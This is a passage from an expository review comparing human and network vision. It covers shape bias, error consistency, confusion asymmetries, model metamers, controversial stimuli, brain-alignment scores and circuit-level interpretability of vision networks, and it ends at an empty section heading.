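Some networks that learn to generate images as well as label them have reached human levels of shape bias. But *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that the balance between shape and texture varies greatly between kinds of object, so a single average across them can mislead.

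### Which part of the claim survives?

The claim holds best for convolutional networks with basic training on ImageNet. When texture and shape conflict, these networks follow texture more often than people do, and they lose more accuracy than people when texture is smoothed away. The original figures probably exaggerate the difference, because texture took up too much of the cue-conflict images and was sometimes hard for people to recognise.

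Not every network has a texture bias, and those that do still use the shapes of an object's parts. They are poor at using how the parts are arranged, though some transformers have largely overcome this weakness. A high shape bias is not enough to show that a network uses arrangement well, because training on restyled images can produce a high shape bias while leaving the network almost as bad at anagrams as before.

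## Do networks and people make the same mistakes?

Accuracy and shape bias both summarize a system's answers over many images, so two systems can have the same score but fail on different images. Researchers check for this by comparing the systems' answers image by image.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted a standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, for this purpose. They call the result error consistency and write it κ. Two observers, who may be people or networks, classify the same images, and each answer counts as right or wrong. The observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Then

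κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two observers would both be right or both be wrong if their mistakes were unrelated. For observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, it is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Suppose two observers each get 80 of 100 images right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on about 64 images and both wrong on about 4, so they agree on 68% by chance. Now suppose their answers turn out like this:

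| | Second observer right | Second observer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First observer right | 70 | 10 |
| First observer wrong | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 images, so κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. κ would be 1 if they had failed on exactly the same images, 0 if their mistakes were unrelated, and negative if each tended to fail where the other succeeded.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, for two equally accurate observers, κ is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement, if the remaining answers were independent. In the example, copying 37.5 of the 100 answers gives 37.5 agreements. The other 62.5 answers agree 68% of the time by chance, which adds 42.5 agreements, for a total of 80.

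A high κ does not prove that two observers use the same strategy. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two methods of sorting a list that always produce the same order, so comparing their results could not distinguish them. Different strategies can also fail on the same images when those images are hard for almost any strategy, perhaps because the object is tiny or blurred.

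Two solvers can use the same strategy and still have a κ close to 0. If both use only colour and see only grey squares and circles, both have to guess, so their mistakes will be unrelated. Geirhos and colleagues are therefore a little too strict in treating similar errors as a necessary condition for a similar strategy. People also lose attention and click on the wrong icon, so even two people with the same strategy will not reach a κ of 1. The κ between two people on the same images is a better standard.

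Differences in accuracy also limit κ, as Klein and colleagues emphasise. If one observer is right on 95% of the images and the other on 50%, they must disagree on at least 45% of them. They would agree on 50% by chance, so κ cannot exceed 0.10. If one observer gets everything right and the other doesn't, κ is always 0. The measure is therefore most informative when the observers are about equally accurate and both make plenty of mistakes.

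### The first comparisons

Geirhos and colleagues used the silhouettes, edge drawings and cue-conflict images from the earlier study of texture bias, along with people's answers to them. They compared these answers with those of 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and with those of CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that was then the leader on Brain-Score. On the cue-conflict images they found these values:

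| Pair of observers | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S had a more brain-like design and a better Brain-Score than ResNet-50, but the two networks made almost the same mistakes, and CORnet-S's were no closer to people's. In general, networks' mistakes were more alike than people's. Agreement was highest, at 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, even though they have 121 and 18 layers respectively. Such agreement is surprising because the internal activity of two copies of one network can differ considerably. Geirhos and colleagues left the reason open, but part of it may be that all these networks learned from the same photographs.

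Some of the gap between people and networks comes from their difference in accuracy. On the silhouettes, people averaged 75% and networks 54%. A person and a network with those scores could not have a κ above 0.56. The difference in accuracy probably limits κ even more on the cue-conflict images, where only the shape counts as the right answer and most networks rely more on texture.

A later, larger study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), compared people with 52 networks, including transformers, on 17 kinds of altered image. A version of CLIP came closest to people, but people still agreed with one another more than any network agreed with them. The gap in agreement was roughly 0.2.

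Klein and colleagues later checked how reliable these figures are. They repeatedly drew images at random from the test sets, allowing repeats, and recalculated κ each time. The spread of the results indicates how much κ depends on which images are in the test. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images, as large as the gap between people and networks.

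That gap remained after the check, because the 2021 figures are averages over many sets of images. The ranking of the networks was less reliable, because every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. Over 10,000 resamples, the new rankings had an average correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.88 with the original, so about 94% of pairs of networks kept their order. The ranking is therefore roughly right, but it isn't precise enough to show which of two networks with similar scores is more human-like. On Brain-Score, a CLIP transformer was clearly first for error consistency, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second. Klein and colleagues recommend collecting at least 1,000 answers from each observer, with images hard enough to keep accuracy around 75%.

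### More accurate than people

The best networks now recognise many altered images better than people do, but their mistakes do not seem to have become more human. On the distorted photographs of LAION-C, Li and colleagues measured κ, the extent to which networks and people get the same images wrong beyond what chance would predict. They found values between about 0.15 and 0.45, much the same range as for older networks.

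Li and colleagues conclude that the networks do well by using different strategies from people, probably including using the background. In one of their distortions, stickers cover between 66% and 92% of the object. The best network still recognised the object in 53% of these photographs, compared with 36% for the best person, and it may have used the background visible between the stickers.

The values of κ are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they look. Only one person saw each photograph, so nobody knows how consistent two people would have been with each other. Differences in accuracy again limit how high κ can be. On photographs covered with geometric shapes, the best network was right 81% of the time and the average person 34%, so κ for that pair could not have exceeded about 0.22, whatever strategies they used.

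In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on four tasks that involve Gestalt grouping, the way people organise the parts of an image into wholes. They had several human answers for each image. The tasks were to name silhouettes, pick the odd one out of three colours, pick the odd one out of three objects, and count the groups of coloured dots in a chart. A model's rank on one task was a poor predictor of its rank on the others, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.62.

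Only the silhouettes could be used to calculate κ. On them, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the ten people, but only four of the 34 matched the average κ between two people, 0.489. All four were commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The median κ of the other 30 was 78% of the human average. The shortfall was much larger for cue-conflict images in 2020, but this difference may partly reflect the choice of images, since the more accurate networks of 2020 were already closer to people on silhouettes than on cue-conflict images.

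Human consistency also varied widely in this test, with κ between individual pairs of people ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. The test used only 80 images, far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend, so the exact number of models that match people is uncertain.

κ can vary freely only when the accuracies are close, although Athreya and Malladi argue that it can do so whatever a model's accuracy is. The people averaged 72% on the silhouettes, and a model that got 95% right could not have a κ above about 0.24 with a person who had that average score. Some of the most accurate models may therefore look less human simply because they make so few mistakes. This can't be the whole explanation, because models with similar accuracy differed a good deal. Several commercial models were as accurate as the four leaders but shared fewer of people's errors.

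### Which people?

People make different mistakes under different conditions, so a model's κ depends on how the human answers were obtained. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 153 people to 960 questions about images. Participants saw an image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and they read the question either only after seeing the image or both before and after.

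People were right 67% of the time after a glimpse without knowing the question, and 81% when they knew the question and had unlimited time. Of 20 vision-language models, 13 beat people in the first condition but only 6 did in the second. People also agreed with one another more in the second condition, where the κ between one person and the majority of the others was 0.63, up from 0.37 in the first. The highest κ between a model and a majority of people was about 0.4.

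The human mistakes a model shared depended on its design. Six of the models, including CLIP, process the image and text separately and then compare the results. All six shared most errors with people who had only glimpsed the image. The other 14 process the image and question together, and 11 of these shared most errors with people who had looked at it for as long as they liked.

The second group was also more accurate, which could have produced this pattern by itself. To check, Kang and colleagues shuffled each model's correct answers among questions that people had found about equally hard. This kept the model's accuracy and the effect of difficulty but removed any finer match with people. For most of the CLIP-like models, the shuffled answers resembled those people gave after a glimpse about as much as the real answers did, so accuracy explains most of that resemblance. But for nine of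 the other 14 models, including all the strongest, accuracy did not fully explain the resemblance to people who had time to search.

Kang and colleagues do not take this as evidence of a shared mechanism. They also asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer in each condition, for example after an 80-millisecond glimpse. The instruction changed between 9% and 60% of the models' answers, but it hardly changed which people's errors the models shared. So asking a model to imitate a hurried person is a poor substitute for testing real people under the same conditions.

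Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong even with unlimited time. For the stronger models, three quarters of these questions came from three of the ten collections. Many of them involve small details in large pictures, which the participants' screens may not have shown clearly.

### What gets mistaken for what?

Error consistency ignores what the wrong answer was. If one observer calls a cat a dog and another calls it a truck, the measure counts them as agreeing because both are wrong. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) examines the wrong answers, particularly whether confusions go both ways. Suppose an observer calls 20% of cats dogs but only 5% of dogs cats. The difference, 0.15, measures how one-sided the confusion is.

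Caglar and colleagues compared networks' answers with about 83,000 human answers to photographs with 12 kinds of distortion, such as noise and low contrast. The photographs came from 16 categories, which form 120 pairs. Within a pair, one category may be mistaken for the other more often than the reverse. Breadth is the share of pairs with any such difference, and strength is the average difference in those pairs.

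| Observer | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.042 |
| All networks | 0.54 | 0.141 |
| Networks trained on one kind of distortion | 0.50 | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on a mixture of noise | 0.58 | 0.025 |

In many pairs of categories, people mistook one category for the other slightly more often than the reverse. Networks showed this imbalance in fewer pairs, but it was stronger. The category that networks wrongly chose most often also tended to change from one distortion to another, more than it did for people.

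Training on distorted images can remove the strong one-sidedness, as the last two rows show, but it leaves networks with a narrower spread of confusions than people have. A network can therefore have the same overall asymmetry as people with a different combination of one-sidedness and breadth. High error consistency did not guarantee a match either. Six of the models ranked most human-like on that measure, including CLIP, had an average breadth of 0.50 on another set of distorted photographs, compared with 0.92 for people.

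The result for strength is more reliable than the result for breadth. Breadth counts every difference, however small, so it tends to rise with the number of answers. It was lower for individual people than for people's pooled answers, which Caglar and colleagues attribute to each person giving fewer answers. Strength did not have this problem. It was between 0.024 and 0.043 for every individual, and between 0.121 and 0.154 for standard networks and networks trained from scratch on distorted images.

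### Images that only a network recognises

Researchers can choose or alter test images themselves, or they can use a network's responses to determine what an image looks like. The second method may expose differences that nobody had thought to test.

Two physically different stimuli are metamers for a system if it responds to them in the same way. A mixture of red and green light can look the same to us as pure yellow light. Networks have metamers too. BagNet, for instance, responds in the same way to a set of image patches regardless of their order.

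Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for many kinds of network. They showed a network a photograph and recorded the activity in one layer. Then they used gradient descent to change the pixels of a random noise image, but not the network's weights, until the image produced nearly the same activity in that layer. All later layers depend on that one, so their activity matched too, and the network gave the new image the same label as the photograph.

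People can usually see that a metamer differs from the photograph. This is not a flaw in the network, because it was trained only to name objects and may rightly discard differences that don't matter for naming. But if it discards only what people also ignore when naming objects, people should be able to name the object in the metamer.

Groups of about twenty people tried to recognise the images, choosing from 16 categories. People did worse when Feather and colleagues had matched a later layer. For the last layers of ten standard networks, people's accuracy was close to chance, and many of the images looked like noise. The networks recognised these images as accurately as the original photographs.

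Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks with a high shape bias from training on restyled photographs. A network can therefore rely more on shape than on texture and still classify an image close to noise as a cat.

Adversarial training helped more. It teaches a network to label images correctly despite adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations computed to switch its answer, for example from "cat" to "dog". People recognised the metamers of these networks more often, while training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Even so, metamers for late layers remained much harder to recognise than photographs. Resistance to adversarial changes did not seem to explain the improvement, because among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers.

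When people could not recognise one network's metamers, other networks usually could not either. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences between images that people and other networks do not ignore, even though the task does not require it to. Networks with high error consistency may therefore fail on the same photographs and still differ greatly in how they treat images that look nothing like photographs.

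### Images made to divide two networks

Metamers test one network at a time. Controversial stimuli are images made so that two networks give confident but different answers. Researchers can then test which network's answer people agree with.

Golan and colleagues introduced the method in 2020, using networks that read handwritten digits or classified small photographs. When an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one classified an image differently, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. But when two adversarially trained networks gave different answers, people often could not recognise anything in the image. The networks had learned to tell objects apart but not to distinguish objects from meaningless patterns, so such images are a less direct test of the networks' boundaries between categories.

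Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to keep the pictures object-like. They took two adversarially trained networks and gave each a different target, such as "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second. A search program then varied the generator's input to minimise

−log f(A) − log g(B),

where f(A) is the probability that the first network gives its target, A, and g(B) is the probability that the second gives its own target, B. If both probabilities are 0.9, the sum is about 0.21. If one is 0.99 and the other is 0.1, it is about 2.31. The search therefore has to convince both networks, because convincing only one leaves the sum high.

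Four networks formed six pairs, and eight categories gave 56 ways to assign different targets to the two networks in a pair. With three images for each combination, there were 1,008 images. Each image went to ten of the 60 participants, who chose between its two target categories.

The four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images made to target the networks. A person's answer matched the majority choice of other people about 86% of the time, so the images were not too ambiguous for people to agree on. Agreement between networks and people stayed near 50% even for images on which all ten people gave the same answer.

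However, the average agreement had to be 50%, no matter how good the networks were. On every image, one network in the pair answered A and the other answered B, so a person who chose A or B agreed with exactly one of them. If people agreed with the first network on 70% of a pair's images, they agreed with the second on 30%. Each network took part in the same number of pairs, so these percentages averaged to 50% across all four networks.

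The method did not force every network to score near 50%. If one of the four had placed the boundary between categories where people do, it would have scored about as high as the human majority, and the others would have scored lower. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this with simulated people whose answers followed one network's predictions, and that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The result with real people therefore shows that none of the four was close to people on these images, but the 50% does not measure how far networks in general are from people.

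Seventeen other adversarially trained networks give a fairer measure because they were not used to make or select the images. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so correcting for chance as κ does gives 0.35 and 0.63. Pairs of these networks agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. Networks that resisted adversarial changes better were not closer to people here either.

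This comparison may still favour people somewhat. The images were designed to divide four networks, and the other 17 had the same general kind of training, so the images may be unusually hard for them too. Nobody searched for images that divide people. Reznik and colleagues note that individual people might have blind spots of their own, which only a search aimed at one person would reveal. Such a search would be hard to carry out because the program tried 22 candidates at a time for up to 500 rounds, so a single run could require up to 11,000 judgements.

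## Can looking inside two systems show whether they compute the same thing?

Researchers can't tell from answers alone how a system gets from an image to its answer, even when the images were designed to make two systems answer differently. They can also look inside the systems. They can record activity in a brain and in a network while both receive the same images, and measure how similar the activity is. Or they can trace how a system's parts produce its answers, then change those parts to check that account.

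### Comparing patterns of activity

Researchers don't know in advance which unit of a network corresponds to which neuron, if any does, so they compare whole patterns of activity. They commonly do this in one of two ways.

In representational similarity analysis, which Mehrer and colleagues used on copies of the same network, researchers make a table for each system showing how much its activity differs between the images in every pair, then correlate the two tables. Linear prediction compares the activity more directly. Researchers use one set of images to find the weighted sum of the network's units that best predicts each signal recorded in the brain, then test the predictions on new images.

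The squares and circles can show how these measures work. Let x₁ be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and x₂ be +1 for red and −1 for blue, so the four images are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Suppose two networks both output x₁ + x₂, which gives shape and colour equal weight. The first, the plain network, adds the activities of two hidden units, x₁ and x₂. The second, the stretched network, has hidden activities 10x₁ and x₂, but the first unit's outgoing weight is 0.1, so the output is the same.

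| Pair of images | Distance in the plain network | Distance in the stretched network |
|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue square | 2 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 2 | 2 |
| Red square, red circle | 2 | 20 |
| Blue square, blue circle | 2 | 20 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2.83 | 20.10 |
| Blue square, red circle | 2.83 | 20.10 |

The correlation between the two columns of distances is only about 0.50, although the networks compute the same thing. In the stretched network, colour hardly affects the distances, yet it affects the output as much as shape does. Linear prediction between the same two networks, by contrast, is perfect, because multiplying x₁ by ten turns one code into the other.

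Both measures can also miss a real difference. Suppose two networks have the plain code in their hidden layers and differ only in the weights after that layer, so that one outputs x₁, the shape, and the other outputs x₂, the colour. Their hidden-layer distances are identical and each hidden layer predicts the other perfectly, but their outputs differ for every blue square and red circle.

Braun and colleagues, who had made a linear network's hidden activity form an elephant without changing its output, also tested how such changes affect similarity scores. They let their networks' weights drift randomly while keeping the output fixed. In networks whose hidden layers could carry information the task did not need, the correlation between distance tables rose and fell unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Hidden activity in these networks also predicted hidden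 activity in others well, including networks that computed a different function. Networks that carried only the information the task needed were poor predictors of the networks that could carry more, even when both computed the same function.

Some theorems, such as Braun and colleagues' result about noisy weights, give conditions under which two networks' representations must match, but a similarity score does not show whether those conditions hold.

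The same freedom may help explain why, in several species and brain regions, the activity that a stimulus evokes drifts over time even while perception and behaviour seem stable. In Braun and colleagues' simulation, a decoder trained on a network's initial activity soon began to fail as the weights changed, although the network's output stayed the same. Comparing activity in this way might therefore fail to match a brain with itself at a later time.

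### Strong signals and weak ones

Training makes some features much stronger than others even when nobody scales them deliberately. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of a string of ones and zeros. A weighted sum of the digits was enough for the easy feature, while the hard one required a much more complicated calculation. The network reported both perfectly on new strings, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in activity and the hard one for about 5%.

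This makes similarity analysis misleading, as it was for the stretched network. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs.

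The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the activity. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The gap also arises because there are more ways to compute a complicated feature. Suppose a network has to report whether two spots differ, where each can be lit or dark. One network might have a unit for "left only" and a unit for "right only", and add them. Another might have a unit for "at least one" and a unit for "both", and subtract the second from the first.

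| Spots lit | "Left only", "right only" | "At least one", "both" | Output of either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 (same) |
| Left | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 (different) |
| Right | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 (different) |
| Both | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 (same) |

The adding network cannot distinguish two dark spots from two lit ones. The subtracting network can, but it cannot distinguish left from right. Their distance tables have a correlation of about −0.79, so the networks look nearly opposite. Predicting one network from the other fails with a linear method and would fail with any other, because each network discards information that the other keeps.

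Researchers often judge a network's brain alignment against how well one person's brain activity predicts another's, assuming that whatever remains unpredicted is noise. Lampinen and colleagues point out that some of the remainder may be real computation that the two brains carry out in incompatible ways. A network could then match the human score by capturing only the features that are easy to compute and strongly represented in everyone's brain.

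Their most extreme case comes from cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Every intermediate step looks meaningless to anyone without the key, but the computation is systematic. It is also very slow, which may be one reason to expect brains and networks to use simpler codes.

### Networks that tie, and brains that do better

In practice, networks are hard to tell apart by their brain-alignment scores. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people who had watched more than a thousand three-second videos. For each network and each of 19 visual regions, they chose the layer that best matched the scans on the training videos, then scored that layer on the test videos.

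V-JEPA 2, a family of networks that learn from video without labels, had the highest scores overall. Two versions of CLIP, one convolutional and one a transformer, scored nearly as high, as did a transformer trained to work out the three-dimensional layout of scenes. These networks have little in common in design, training images or purpose. The scores were consistently lower for 26 networks trained on indoor scenes, but they could not show which of the top networks was best, because in most regions several scored within the margin of error of the highest.

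With linear prediction, the best networks predicted a person's brain scans at least as well as another person's scans did. This is a weak benchmark because a single person's scans are noisy. The average of the other nine people's scans predicts much better, and Höfling and colleagues suggest that it may be a more meaningful target.

Höfling and colleagues then required more than a high score in one region. V1 in one person should resemble V1 in another person most, nearby stages such as V2 somewhat less, and distant regions less still. Suppose one person's V1 scores 1.0 when compared with another person's V1, 0.8 with their V2 and 0.3 with a region that responds to faces. A network layer that scores 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9 matches V1 just as well, but it resembles the other two regions too much to be a good model of V1. Höfling and colleagues call the full list of scores a region's alignment pattern,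 and measured how well a network's pattern correlated with the brain's.

These patterns were very consistent from person to person and differed between regions. In six regions, including V1, V2 and V3, they also resembled the pattern of anatomical connection strengths between regions more than chance would predict. Those connections were measured in 1,065 other people. No network matched the brain patterns as closely as people's brains matched each other. The networks with the highest scores in a region often did not have the pattern closest to the brain's, and the V-JEPA networks, which had led the ranking, matched most regions' patterns poorly.

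This is good evidence against treating the leading networks as interchangeable models of a brain region. Matching alignment patterns would be weaker evidence in a network's favour, because the patterns consist of the same similarity scores as before. A network could in principle reproduce all of them and still use the information differently. Höfling and colleagues distinguish between a network that is a useful tool for predicting brain activity and one that computes as the brain does, and they ask for causal tests of the second claim.

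### When the best fit is the wrong model

Linear prediction lets researchers adjust a network's activity to fit the data, and the more freely they can adjust it, the better the fit. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether the best-fitting network is then the right one. This can't be checked with real people, so they replaced the people with networks.

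They began with about 4.5 million human judgements. In each trial, a person had seen three photographs of objects and picked the odd one out. To predict these choices from a network, Avitan and Golan multiplied its activity X by a matrix of adjustable weights W, and calculated how similar each pair of photographs was as

S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ.

The two most similar photographs belong together, so the third is probably the odd one out. If photographs a and b have a similarity of 2, a and c of 1, and b and c of 0, the probability of choosing c is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or about 67%. People's choices are about that predictable, and the researchers scaled the similarities so that each network's choices varied as much as people's do.

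After fitting 20 networks to the human judgements, the researchers used one network at a time to simulate the participants' choices. They then fitted all 20 from scratch to these simulated choices, including the network that had generated them. If the method works, that network should predict the choices best. It did so less than 20% of the time with a few thousand trials, less than half the time with 100,000 (a typical size for a small experiment), and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. Picking a network at random would be right 5% of the time.

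The mistakes were systematic, with a convolutional version of CLIP repeatedly giving the best fit to choices that other networks had made. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help. The mistakes seem to arise because fitting reshapes the networks until they resemble one another. In the example above, one weight of 10 turns the plain code into the stretched one, and their activity is then identical. With less freedom to adjust the weights, the right network was easier to identify, but all the networks predicted people's real choices worse.

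The simulations used choices rather than brain recordings, so they do not show how often linear prediction picks the wrong model of a brain region. They were also easier than a real study in one respect, because the right model was always among the 20 candidates. In a real study, none of the networks exactly matches the human brain. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing images on which the models disagree, which is the same idea as controversial stimuli.

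### Reading a circuit from the weights

Similarity scores compare the activity of whole layers. The alternative is to work out what particular parts do and how they are connected. This is at least possible for an artificial network, because every weight is available. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for InceptionV1, an older convolutional network, and called a group of connected features a circuit.

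Their best-known example is a family of units that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. Each unit receives input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer through a small grid of weights. Along the path of the curve, the weights are positive for detectors with a similar orientation and negative for those with the opposite orientation, so pieces of the right curve at each point increase the unit's response. For example, if the unit adds up three points with weights of +1 and −1, the right arc gives 3, while an arc that bends the other way gives −3, which the network replaces with zero.

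Olah and colleagues offer seven kinds of evidence that these units detect curves. Some are standard in neuroscience, such as finding which photographs excite a unit most, or drawing artificial curves and rotating them. When a curve turns away from one unit's preferred orientation, that unit stops responding and the next one in the family starts. Other evidence requires access to the network's weights, which show that later units that detect circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors, as expected if those units detect curves.

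Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, examined one of the units in more detail. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the unit had responded. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for about 55% of the unit's total activity. That left about 45% to explain, though some of it came from faint curves he had missed. Strong responses were much more selective for curves than weak ones. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the units' responses by several standard deviations.

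The most persuasive test was to rebuild the circuit. In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of how the learned network works. The hand-set units responded to curves of many sizes and orientations in roughly the same way as the learned ones. So the algorithm the researchers describe can produce most of the learned units' behavior, although *Zoom In* mentions many smaller weights whose role nobody had worked out.

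Neuroscientists believe that some biological neurons detect curves too. Curve units in many artificial networks respond slightly more when short lines stick out from the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Similarly, when another team searched for the image that most excites a particular neuron in a macaque's V4, one of the best was a circular shape with lines sticking out. *Curve Detectors* rightly calls this weak evidence, because it concerns only one neuron.

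A better test would be to find a feature in a network first and then look for it in a brain. Olah and colleagues suggest trying this with their high-low frequency detectors, units that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth or blurred area on the other. This pattern often marks the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. Searching a brain for such features is slow because, as *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* explains, there are far too many possible images to show an animal in the time available. Researchers therefore train a network, called a digital twin, to imitate the recorded neurons, and use it to search for the images those neurons respond to most strongly.

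*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used digital twins for macaques and mice, and reports that many neurons have one set of features that excites them and another that suppresses them. Curve detectors fit that description because curves of the opposite orientation inhibit them, but many other circuits would fit it too.

### Do different networks share features?

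Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four networks, including AlexNet and a ResNet, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They suspected that networks in general learn the same features and circuits, but called their evidence anecdotal. They said the main difficulty is that a unit that detects fur and one that detects dogs' bodies will be active on many of the same photographs, so a high correlation between two units does not show that they detect the same feature.

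Single units are also not always the right things to compare. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Elsewhere in the network, one layer has a unit for cars, but the next layer spreads that information over units that mostly detect dogs. This probably lets the network use fewer units, and it does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

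Researchers now often separate such mixtures with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that describes each pattern of activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. It learns both the list and which features to choose, so that the sum matches the original activity as closely as possible. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to the network that Olah and colleagues had studied. The curve units had gaps at some orientations, and the autoencoder found more curve detectors that filled gaps and were not visible in any single unit.

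Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, extended the method to three transformers at once: DINOv2, SigLIP and one trained on ImageNet labels. In each training step, the autoencoder represents one network's activity with a few features, then uses them to rebuild the activity of all three. The features it learned ranged from colours and simple shapes to parts of animals and crowds of faces. Features that the networks shared tended to be more important for rebuilding their activity. DINOv2 also had some features of its own.

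This is better evidence of overlap than anecdotes, but the method is trained to find what the networks have in common. The problem of the fur and the dog's body also remains, because a feature counts as shared if it can be worked out from each network's activity, even if the networks compute it differently or don't use it. Thasarathan and colleagues partly address this by making a separate image for each network that excites the same shared feature as strongly as possible. Differences between the images show where the networks' versions of the feature diverge.

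People also have to work out what a feature is, and they can be confident but wrong. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed people examples of a feature from one of six transformers and asked them to click where it would be active in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance, people scored 86 for the larger of two transformers trained on labels, but about 71 for DINOv2 and SigLIP. In a second task, people described the features in words. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, but their descriptions of those features agreed the least. So when people give two features the same name, that is weak evidence that the features are the same.

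### How a transformer judges "same" or "different"

Detecting curves is only a small part of vision. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) tried to explain how a network does a whole task, the same-different judgements on which transformers had generalised well. Each image contained two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and the network had to decide whether they matched in both. The researchers trained several pretrained transformers on this task and concentrated on the one from CLIP.

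Lepori and colleagues first looked at the transformer's attention. Each layer has twelve separate attention calculations, called heads. In the first half of the network, most heads passed information between patches of the same object. Around the sixth layer this changed abruptly, and heads began to pass information to each object's patches from the other object and the background. They call the stages before and after this change perceptual and relational. A transformer that started from random weights had almost no heads that passed information within an object.

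Attention only shows where information could flow, so the researchers changed the network's activity directly. Suppose an image contains a red square and a blue square, and the right answer is "different". They ran the network on another image, took the part of its activity that seemed to encode red, and put it in place of the part that encoded blue. If the network compares colours as they thought, it should now answer "same". It usually did when they made the swap in the early layers. They could also change an object's shape without disturbing its colour, so the network stores the two separately. From about the fifth layer, the swaps stopped working, presumably because the comparison had already begun.

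To test how general the comparison was, the researchers also inserted activity that no real object had produced. The network could still compare colours and shapes made by adding the codes of two real ones, and it did fairly well with blends. It did poorly with values drawn at random from the usual range and failed with completely random ones. So the comparison worked beyond a fixed list of objects, but not for every input.

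In a harder version of the task, the network was shown two pairs of objects and had to classify whether both pairs had the same relation. A pair of matching squares and a pair of matching circles count as the same, and so do two mismatched pairs. This requires determining whether each pair matches, then comparing the two results. Lepori and colleagues found one pattern of activity that represented "same" and another that represented "different", whatever the objects looked like. Adding the "different" pattern to the network's fifth-layer activity for a matching pair reliably made the network treat that pair as mismatched.

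Adding it had much less effect in later layers, although a decoder could still read the judgement from them almost perfectly. The network no longer used that information there.

In the last experiment, Lepori and colleagues used the explanation to guide training. They trained transformers from random weights, with and without small changes to the loss that reward storing shape and colour separately, or directing attention within objects first and between them later.

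| Extra reward in training | Accuracy, two objects | Accuracy, two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 50.1% |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 54.4% |
| Attention in stages | 93.9% | 50.1% |
| Both | not reported | 94.1% |

On the harder task, the transformers needed both rewards to do better than roughly chance. Even then, accuracy fell to 77.4% on shapes and colours that had appeared in training but never together. The experiment is good evidence that the two stages help a transformer learn these tasks, but it does not show that they are necessary in general. The small convolutional networks that Gupta and colleagues trained learned to judge sameness without attention. However, their receptive fields grow with depth, so their early processing is also more local than their later processing.

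Lepori and colleagues see a loose parallel with the brain, where a first sweep of activity from V1 onwards represents the image and feedback may then help relate the objects in it. But their transformer has no feedback, and nobody has made the corresponding swaps in a brain.

### What disabling a part can show

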